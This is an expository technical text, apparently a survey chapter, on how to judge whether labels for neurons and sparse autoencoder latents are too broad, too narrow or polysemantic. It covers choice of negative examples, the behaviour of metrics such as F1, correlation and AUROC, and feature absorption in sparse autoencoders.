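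The study's unit 183 in layer conv5 may be partly like this. A second network generated images that strongly activated the unit, and the people who looked at them saw dogs. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. However, the class with the highest average activation was "monitor", so the unit may also respond to something unrelated to dogs.

A unit can still have many false positives after its label is widened. ImageNet has three classes of bus, which Gale and colleagues combined to test units in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. An earlier method, Network Dissection, had identified these units as bus detectors by comparing where they were active in an image with where the buses were. For every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most showed no bus. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the best Network Dissection score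 had no buses in its top 100 images. It was active on 99% of the bus images, but also on 82% of the others.

The researchers suggest that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. They don't say what its false positives have in common, so the unit could be broad or polysemantic. The study used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, so the unit's more than 120,000 false positives were not mistakes by the network. The unit's firing therefore cannot be enough to make the network classify an image as a Monarch.

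### Different concepts at different activation levels

Naming a unit after its strongest activations would be fairly safe if the weaker ones were just fainter responses to the same thing. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) examined this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Their main experiments used a ResNet18 network trained to recognise scenes, and photographs whose contents people had outlined and labelled.

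Earlier studies of this type looked only at the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labels, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matched the parts of the images where the activation fell within that range.

Unit 455 responded to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. If each unit were named after what it responded to in its highest range, many of its weaker activations would be false positives. These would be evidence of polysemanticity only for unit 368, where they came from unrelated concepts, because the name for unit 455 would simply be too narrow.

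The researchers read the labels of 128 units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range of activations. In an earlier study that used only the highest activations, the figure was 31%. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a unit with five descriptions has more chances to include something unrelated than a unit with one.

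The descriptions themselves fit loosely. La Rosa and colleagues' "activation coverage" is precision in the terms used here, and their "detection accuracy" is recall. Both are measured over areas of the image. The last column gives the share of units whose label for that range was "unspecialised", usually a list of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Activation range | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised |
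|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The highest-scoring labels are the least informative. They are lists of colours, and the search returns similar lists for untrained networks, so they are probably poor evidence of what a unit has learned. In the strongest activation range, the labels name recognisable things, but on average 78% of the activated area lies outside the labelled regions. Some of this is unavoidable because a unit's activation map is much coarser than the outline of an object.

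Two later studies make it less likely that careless outlines or a poor search explain the rest. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used a segmentation model instead of people to draw the outlines. Precision in the strongest range was 0.21 with the model's outlines and 0.18 with the human ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the best combination of labels. The usual search had missed that combination for 9% of units in a ResNet and 39% in a DenseNet, but finding it barely increased the overlap between label and activation. For the affected ResNet units, the overlap (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

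The weaker activations also seem to affect the network's output, so they aren't all noise. When La Rosa and colleagues blocked the strongest range of activations, the network changed its answer for 14% of images. Blocking any one of the three middle ranges changed it for 12% to 13%. The ranges can contain very different numbers of activations, so these figures don't show that each weak activation matters as much as each strong one.

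Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, they recorded the activations of individual units on news stories from four categories. In the units most strongly associated with a category, activations for different categories tended to cluster around different levels, with limited overlap. One unit in a Llama model was mainly associated with science and technology. The science stories near its average activation were about topics such as microprocessors, while those near the upper end were often also about business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. For a unit like this, stories from the middle of the range represent the category better than those from the top.

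Other research finds less separation. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes earlier results in which the categories that activate a neuron overlap across activation levels, although the tokens become more alike as activation rises. If that is typical, looking only at the strongest activations would make neurons look more selective than they are, and dividing the activations into ranges would only partly correct this.

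Weaker activations still need checking in larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. They found that neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models become more selective as models grow, while the others remain less selective. The selective group grows more slowly than the total, so it makes up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. They illustrate selectivity with the inputs that activated each neuron most, the same kind of examples that made unit 1199 look like a butterfly detector.

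### The title neuron

A probe can give a misleadingly good score even when it is tested on a whole dataset and not just on the top activations. Gurnee and colleagues probed a language model for tokens in the titles of arXiv papers and found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95. Paper titles accounted for less than half of all the neuron's activations, and the rest were on section titles.

The neuron therefore appears to be broad, and "title or heading" would be a better label. The researchers trace the high score to the negative examples. Someone with no particular alternative in mind would naturally sample random tokens that are not in titles, and very few of those are in section titles.

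Suppose a collection of papers has a million tokens, with 1,000 in paper titles and 1,500 in section titles. A neuron fires on all 2,500 of these and no others. The table shows its scores with three sets of negatives, using all 1,000 paper-title tokens as positives each time.

| Negatives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 random tokens | about 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 random tokens and 2,000 from section titles in other papers | about 2,003 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
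| All 999,000 other tokens | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The random sample is unbiased, since the neuron fires on about 0.15% of its negatives, the same share as in the full text. The base-rate formula would correctly convert this rate into a precision of 0.40. But six errors among 4,000 negatives seem too few to investigate. A researcher who read those six tokens would have found that they all came from section titles.

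Graphs can hide the problem in the same way. If a researcher plots a neuron's activations on titles and non-titles as two histograms, each scaled to its own total, the section titles form an almost invisible bump in the non-title histogram. Gurnee and colleagues noticed them by plotting raw counts instead.

The second set of negatives clearly shows that the neuron also responds to section titles, but the precision of 0.33 applies only to that dataset because it depends on how many section titles the researcher included. A set like this helps identify what else the neuron responds to, but measuring how often it does so requires the full text or a large random sample.

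### Choosing negatives that could prove the label wrong

A negative example can reveal that a unit is too broad only if the wider concept covers it and the label does not. In Gurnee and colleagues' politician example, a unit for everything political and a unit for people in general both fire on every politician's name, so only the negatives can distinguish them from a politician unit:

| Negatives | The political unit fires on | The person unit fires on |
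|---|---|---|
| Names of other people | None of them | All of them |
| Random tokens | The few that are political | The few that refer to people |
| Other people's names and phrases like "The Democratic Party" | The political phrases | The names |

Random tokens can hide the errors of the political unit as well as those of the person unit if the text is rarely about politics. Only the third set has many examples that could expose errors in both units.

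It therefore helps to list the most plausible wider concepts before collecting the data, and to include negatives for each. The researcher should report the false positive rate separately for each kind of negative. If the person unit fires on every non-politician's name and on none of the political phrases, those two rates identify it much better than a single precision score, which depends on how many of each kind of negative the dataset contains.

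Carefully chosen negatives cover only the alternatives that someone has thought of. Nobody probing for "prime factors" would think of adding "International Coven". Such negatives work well for showing that a unit is broad, but finding unrelated concepts requires a large sample of ordinary inputs, including the ones that activate the unit most.

The available data may lack some negatives. La Rosa and Gilpin's work on optimal explanations includes a unit that the usual search described as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset had no pictures of a ball pit in a dining room, so the exception had been tested only for flowers. The better search applied the exception only to flowers, giving "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit".

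The positive examples need the same care, because they determine which misses can appear. If every politician in the dataset were a United States senator, a unit that responds only to senators would have perfect recall for "politician". Adding mayors and foreign ministers would show that the unit is too narrow.

Labelling enough examples can be expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check one description of one vision neuron against every image in their dataset would cost about $600. They reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30 by favouring images that activated the neuron strongly and that another model rated as likely to match the description, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Choosing images by activation alone worked less well but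 was still much better than choosing at random. A researcher could use the same idea to find a title neuron's section titles without reading thousands of tokens that don't activate it.

Labeling mistakes can also look like errors by the unit. The crowd workers in that study gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 show a lizard, and one worker with that error rate labels them all. The worker would mark about 9 of the real lizards and about 1,300 other images as lizards. A perfect lizard neuron would not fire on those 1,300 images, so it would seem to miss more than 99% of lizards and look extremely narrow. When a unit seems to miss a rare concept, it is worth checking that the concept is really there before interpreting the miss.

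## Which scores notice that a label is too broad or too narrow

The butterfly units in AlexNet did very well on some scores and very badly on others, so it matters which scores can detect a wrong label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces an evaluation to two lists, one giving the unit's activation on each input and the other giving whether the described concept is present in that input. Each score is a formula that compares the two lists. The evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit this pattern.

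### The pet neuron

The paper's first example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The test data are six pictures. The neuron fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels with the unit as the predictor, so precision and recall are swapped relative to the paper's.

| Label | Pictures with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
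|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and carry the label, divided by the number that do either. It ranks labels in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

If a neuron activates on every picture of a pet and on no others, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have a precision of 1, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision therefore doesn't show that "animal" is too broad. Asking people whether a description fits a unit's strongest activations has the same weakness. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow, but they have the same recall as "pet" because every picture of a dog or cat activates the neuron. Of these labels, only "pet" has an F1 and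 IoU of 1.

### Deleting and adding labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct label and removes it from each positive input with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to other inputs at random until about twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both tests.

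The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones. The real units came from eight settings, including neurons in image classifiers, detectors for bird features and GPT-2 neurons that predict common tokens. The simulated units matched their labels perfectly and fired on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

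| Metric | Real units whose score fell after deleting labels | Real units whose score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% |
| AUROC with unit and label exchanged | 95% | 59% |

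Recall's 46% is roughly what chance would produce, because deleting labels at random raises recall slightly for some units and lowers it slightly for others, leaving it unchanged on average.

Five metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the averages first) and AUPRC, the area under a precision-recall curve. This AUPRC treats the unit's firing as the truth. The version that treats the label as the truth passed with real units but failed with simulated units that fired on half of the inputs. For those simulated units, doubling the labels covers almost every input, so almost no unlabeled inputs remain to count as false positives.

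F1 fell after the deletions for 94% of units on average, but for only 57% of the output neurons in a network that classifies scenes. An overly strict cut-off for firing could explain this. If a unit counts as firing on only three or four images, its F1 after the deletions depends mostly on whether those images happen to keep their labels.

### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a share γ of inputs carries a label and a simulated unit fires on exactly those inputs. Removing half of the labels lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1. Doubling the number of labeled inputs instead lowers recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1. In both cases, F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5, however rare the concept is.

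Accuracy falls by only γ/2 in the first test and γ in the second. For a single ImageNet class, which covers about one image in 1,000, these drops are about 0.0005 and 0.001. They are small because nearly all of the score comes from images that neither activate the unit nor carry the label.

AUROC drops by 0.25 when the labels double, but only by γ / (2(2 − γ)) when half of them are removed, which is about 0.00025 for one ImageNet class. Removing half the labels turns half of the unit's firings into false positives, but AUROC compares these with all the unlabelled images, of which they make up only one in 2,000. AUROC therefore barely drops for a broad or polysemantic unit when the concept is rare. Informedness, which was so high for a Monarch butterfly unit, has the same weakness.

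The AUC used by Oikarinen and colleagues swaps the roles of unit and label, so this version barely changes when a label is too broad. Readers therefore need to check which version a paper uses.

Correlation does not have this problem. It is close to √(precision × recall) when the concept is rare and the unit is either on or off, so it is about 0.71 in both tests.

F1 passes the tests, but for some units it can still miss that a label is too broad. The researchers' algebra implies that adding a label to random inputs lowers F1 only if the share of unlabelled inputs on which the unit fires is less than half its current F1. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the GoogLeNet unit that was active on most images without a bus is far from meeting this condition, so adding the label "bus" to random photographs would raise its F1.

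### Sampling half the inputs from the top activations

Labelling every input is expensive, so researchers often use top-and-random sampling, in which they take some inputs from the unit's strongest activations and draw the rest at random. OpenAI's 2023 method for explaining the neurons of GPT-2 XL does this. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation no longer passed the test, because it fell for only 60% of real units after they added extra labels.

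Correlation over the top 25 inputs and 25 random ones usually misses an overly broad label when the concept is rare. If a concept covers one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it adds the label to about one in 1,000 of the others. The chance that any of the 25 random inputs gains the label is therefore about 2.5%. In the simulation, correlation fell in 2.7% of runs at this base rate. The top 25 inputs already carry the label, so a description that is much too broad can keep a perfect score.

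Researchers can sample more of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly if they weight the results to correct for this, as Oikarinen and colleagues did in their crowd-sourcing study. That study also favored images that another model rated as likely to match the description, which is more useful for finding misses.

Another weakness of these samples is that they mix passages on which a neuron is very active with passages on which it is mostly inactive, so anything that separates the two groups scores well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined OpenAI's data for 400 neurons, where each file lists the five most activating passages first. A rule based only on the order of the passages reached an average correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4, which read both the description and the text. Chen chose the rule after seeing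 the data, which somewhat inflates its score, but a vague description could clearly do well on such a sample.

### Units whose concepts are known

The two tests check only whether damaging a correct label lowers its score. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each metric could find the correct label among wrong ones. They used units with a known purpose, such as the output neuron for one ImageNet class, and scored every unit against every candidate label. The results below show how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, averaged over ten settings, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

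| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall (their precision) | 0.80 |
| Precision (their recall) | 0.67 |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 0.66 |

The average for precision obscures a large drop. Precision scored 0.999 when the candidate labels were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but 0.083 after 400 broader categories were added, each with its own neuron. A neuron for one breed of dog has the same precision for "dog" as for the breed, so precision had looked reliable only because the original candidates included no broader labels. With the broader categories included, correlation still scored 0.94 and F1 scored 0.88.

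Cosine similarity has a different flaw. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature detectors, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics did not change. The next layer could cancel such a constant, so the constant gives no information about what a unit detects, which is a good reason to prefer correlation.

Most of these units were trained to match their labels, and the researchers warn that hidden neurons may behave differently. The ranking of the metrics is therefore less certain for hidden neurons, which are the units people most want to interpret.

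### Whether random labels can stand in for real concepts

People wouldn't describe a dog neuron as detecting "dogs and a random selection of other photographs". To see whether using such unrealistic labels affects the results, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. They made labels too broad by replacing each ImageNet class with the smallest category that contains it, and too narrow by replacing each broader category with its largest subclass.

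The same five metrics passed with real narrower and wider concepts. F1 fell for nearly all units with a wider concept and for 92% with a narrower one, compared with 97% after random deletions. The researchers call the results "essentially identical", which describes the pass/fail verdicts better than some of the percentages. With wider labels, AUROC with unit and label exchanged fell for 52% of units, compared with 17% in the random test. A likely reason is that a real category often contains many more images than the random test adds.

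Real concepts also differ from random ones in a way that this check barely explores. A unit is much more likely to respond to the neighbours of its concept than to random inputs. Suppose a unit fires on all 400 dogs in a dataset, on 60 of its 100 wolves and on nothing else:

| Label | True positives | False positives | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 400 | 60 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Dog or wolf | 460 | 0 | 40 | 0.96 |
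| Dog, plus 100 random other images | 400 | 60 | 100 | 0.83 |

Adding random images lowers F1, but adding wolves raises it. Neither "dog" nor "dog or wolf" is exactly right, and the tests don't determine which is the better name. They show that a metric can be used to rule out a badly wrong label, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the metric.

A good metric also needs suitable test data. Zhang and colleagues report a rule for the letter "b" that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

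### What one score leaves undetected

F1 fell to 0.67 in both tests, so you can't tell from F1 alone whether a label is too narrow or too broad. A third possibility is that the unit is polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as an "or" of concepts, so they count a label that names only one of those concepts as too specific. In this invented table, each unit fires equally often on each of the things listed for it.

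| Unit fires on | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | Dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lipstick and boars | Lipstick | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Dogs only | Dog or cat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With precision and recall, we can tell the last unit from the other two but, as in the catalogue example, we can't tell the broad unit (dogs and cats) from the polysemantic one (lipstick and boars).

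Treating those two cases alike makes sense for grading a description, since both labels leave out half of what activates the unit. It doesn't help decide whether a unit is polysemantic, and the label "lipstick or boar" would get a perfect score on every metric that passed.

### Scoring false positives and misses separately

Several recent methods give a description more than one score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four, two of which correspond roughly to misses and false positives. "Clarity" measures whether texts that a language model writes to fit the description activate the unit more than ordinary text does. "Purity" measures whether the unit's strongest activations fall on ordinary texts that a language model has rated as containing the concept.

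One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Its purity was high because the texts that activated it did contain the word, but its clarity was low because most texts about belts do not contain the expression. A narrow unit with too broad a label shows this pattern. Another unit's label captured its main concept, but its purity was low, which Puri and colleagues take as a clear sign of polysemanticity. A broad unit could also have low purity, so telling the two apart would require checking the other texts that activate the unit.

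Purity averages precision over every level of recall, so it drops with false positives and also when the unit barely activates on many texts that contain the concept. In one of FADE's examples, a unit whose description was too broad had low purity.

The separate scores are still informative when they move in opposite directions, a difference that a single combined score could hide. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents had higher average purity than descriptions of neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues found a group of latents whose descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce text that strongly activated those latents.

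*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more cases. One latent had been described as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description never activated it. It actually responded to Dart, a programming language. Another had been described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Generated texts are much worse at exposing a label that is too narrow. Every generated text about dogs would activate a pet neuron, so the label "dog" would look perfect. The negatives are ordinary texts, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of these also contain the concept, so researchers tend to choose metrics that tolerate missing labels. The description score in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* is one such metric, an AUROC. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by measuring recall on generated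 inputs and precision on natural ones, then computing F1 from the two.

If a generated text fails to activate a unit, either the description is wrong or the unit responds unreliably to its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish the two by generating texts without using the description. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, ask for 10 similar ones, and define the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

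Human raters confirmed that the generated texts were usually fair tests. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Sensitivity resembles recall, but it is measured against what the examples seem to have in common rather than a label that a researcher chose. The model writing the texts could still overlook a subtle condition that all 15 examples share.

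In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate failures of the latent from failures of its description. "Missed context" covers descriptions that leave out a topic or tone common to all the activating texts, which makes the label too broad. "Noisy activation" covers latents whose activating texts have no coherent pattern. People judge a small number of latents, helped by three automatic descriptions and three metrics for each, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. This gives more information than a single score, but the automatic descriptions may all make the same mistake.

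With artificial data, researchers don't have to guess what the true concepts are. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on 16,384 known features and calculates precision, recall and F1 for each latent against the feature it matches best. It reports averages over all latents, which can hide whether individual latents are too broad or too narrow. If half of the latents were too broad and half too narrow, the averages would look the same as if every latent made a moderate number of both errors.

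The separate scores can also be noisy for real models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored latents in two language models repeatedly, on different random samples of text from the same collection, and estimated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. For purity, the share was about zero in both models. For a test in which a language model picks out activating passages, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. A low purity score from a single sample is therefore weak evidence that a latent is broad or polysemantic, and it is worth checking whether the score stays low on a fresh sample.

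## Sparse autoencoder features that miss words they should detect

Some of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested did not activate on texts that people could hardly tell apart from the ones that did activate them. One reason is that training rewards a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for keeping its latents inactive. If a more specific latent can replace a general latent on some inputs, the general latent may stop activating on them. A probe counts those inputs as misses, so the general latent looks narrower than its label.

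### How training rewards silence

An SAE converts a layer's activations, a, into a longer list of latents, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of fitted weights, and b_enc and b_dec are fitted constants. Each latent has an encoder direction (its row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (its column of W_dec), which determines what it adds to the reconstruction â. The two directions can differ. The function σ sets low values to zero, as ReLU does with every negative number, so most latents are zero on any given input.

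In the standard design, training minimises

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. Without the second term, the SAE could combine thousands of latents on every input, and no single latent would need to mean anything on its own. The penalty is based on the assumption that only a few of a model's many features are present in any one input, so an explanation that uses few latents is more likely to match the real features. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

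### A task with known answers

It is hard to tell whether a latent has missed its concept if people disagree about where the concept applies. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by labeling each token with its first letter, which is not open to dispute ("short" begins with S).

They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activations at that word and trained a dense probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Using a 1-sparse probe to choose the latents gave almost identical scores. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000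 or 65,000 latents.

None of the SAEs matched the dense probes' F1. The probes used the same activations that the SAEs take as input, so those activations contained information about the first letter. No single latent detected the letter as accurately as the probes did.

### Narrow at low L0, broad at high L0

The letter latents' errors depended heavily on L0. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Under Gurnee and colleagues' rule, a researcher using an SAE with a very low L0 would conclude that its "starts with S" latent was narrow. Another researcher, studying the same layer of the same language model with a higher-L0 SAE, would conclude that the latent was broad or polysemantic. Their conclusions would differ because of the SAEs, not the language model.

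Sparse SAEs might miss letters because detecting them would take up a larger share of L0, the sum of all the latents' firing rates. If every letter had a perfect latent, exactly one of the 26 would fire on each alphabetic token, accounting for one unit of L0. That is 5% of the total in an SAE with an L0 of 20, but 0.5% in one with an L0 of 200.

Raising L0 changes precision and recall in the same direction as lowering the cut-off on an existing latent, but it requires training another SAE with different latents. One latent's precision-recall curve therefore cannot show the precision and recall of its counterpart at another L0.

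The average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings, because the best L0 varied by letter. The sparsest SAEs worked best for rare letters such as Z.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the dense probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Another latent, 1085, activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

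About 59 latents are active on an average token, so another latent firing on "short" would be unremarkable by itself. But Chanin and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that latent 1085 has taken over the letter information.

The first is the latent's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. So latent 1085's direction contains some of the S direction, mixed with other information about the word "short".

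The second is its strength, which on "short" is about five times the magnitude of latent 6510. Latent 1085's direction is only a fifth as similar to the S direction, so it adds about the same amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

The third is its effect on the model's answer. The researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the score (logit) for S minus the average score for the other 25 letters. They also added back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter.

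That effect could have come from something else in latent 1085, such as the meaning of "short". To check, the researchers removed only the S direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. So the effect on the spelling task came from the S component.

In feature absorption, a latent appears to track a concept but doesn't fire on some seemingly arbitrary cases. A more specific latent fires on those cases and supplies the concept's direction instead. Someone who read latent 6510's strongest activations would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that it misses others.

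### Why absorption lowers the loss

To find out what causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. The features had perpendicular directions, and each had a strength of 1 when present. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, without errors.

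The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, just as the word "short" always starts with S. Latent 0 now fired on feature 0 except when feature 1 was also present. Its precision for feature 0 was still 1, but its recall fell to 0.8, because feature 1 accompanied a fifth of feature 0's occurrences. Latent 1 fired on feature 1, and its decoder direction was a mixture of features 0 and 1. The SAE still learned the two independent features perfectly.

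A short calculation shows why the penalty favours this result. Let p be the direction of the general feature (the parent) and c the direction of the specific one (the child), both of length 1 and perpendicular. Let δ be the amount of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | p − δc | p |
| Child latent | c | c + δp |

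If only the parent feature is present, the input is p. The parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent 0, so the reconstruction is p. If both are present, the input is p + c, and the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ, so the first term of the loss doesn't discourage absorption. The second term does depend on δ, because the activations add up to 2 − δ whenever both features are present. With the frequencies in the artificial data, the average sum for these two latents is

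0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20

The loss falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors a larger δ, meaning more absorption.

The result also holds if every decoder direction must have length 1. This matters because the proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs more, which might seem to hide activity from the penalty. With the length fixed at 1, the child latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²), so the sum when both features are present is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

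Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a slightly larger artificial dataset, using an SAE that limits the number of active latents directly instead of through this penalty. If one latent can represent two features, the SAE can activate another latent for something else without exceeding the limit.

### Why a lower cut-off may not help

In real models, features vary in strength, and a child may sometimes occur without its parent. The researchers tried both changes and found partial absorption, in which the parent latent still fires but more weakly. When the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent responded like this:

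| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the latent misses all three cases that include the child feature. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 recovers two of them. No cut-off can separate the third from inputs where neither feature is present, because the latent's activation is the same on both.

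In the calculation above, reading the latent's value before σ sets it to zero would not recover the missing words. With complete absorption, the parent latent's encoder gives (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 when both features are present, and also gives 0 when neither is. A real SAE has constants and thousands of other features that could separate the two cases slightly, but nothing in training encourages this separation. To find the missing words, a researcher has to look at the other latents or the original activations.

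### Feature splitting

A letter latent can also miss words because the SAE has divided the letter between several latents, which is called feature splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens beginning with a capital "L". Each is an ordinary narrow unit. The label "starts with L" is too broad for either one, and adding "lower-case" or "capital" corrects it.

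To detect feature splitting, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time and counted a new latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent made much difference, so N had not split. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would work about as well.

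Absorption rarely produces such a jump, because each absorbing latent usually covers the variants of only one word. Suppose 1,000 test tokens begin with S. In one SAE, the letter has split into a latent for 600 lower-case tokens and another for 400 capitalised ones. In another SAE, the main latent fires on 900 tokens, and 25 words with four variants each have their own absorbing latents. Assume that no latent has any false positives:

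| Latents in the probe | F1 with splitting | F1 with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent only | 0.750 | 0.947 |
| One more latent | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 25 more latents | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first added latent raises F1 by 0.25 in the SAE with splitting but by only 0.002 in the SAE with absorption. A researcher who stopped after adding one latent in the SAE with absorption would conclude that the remaining misses were noise.

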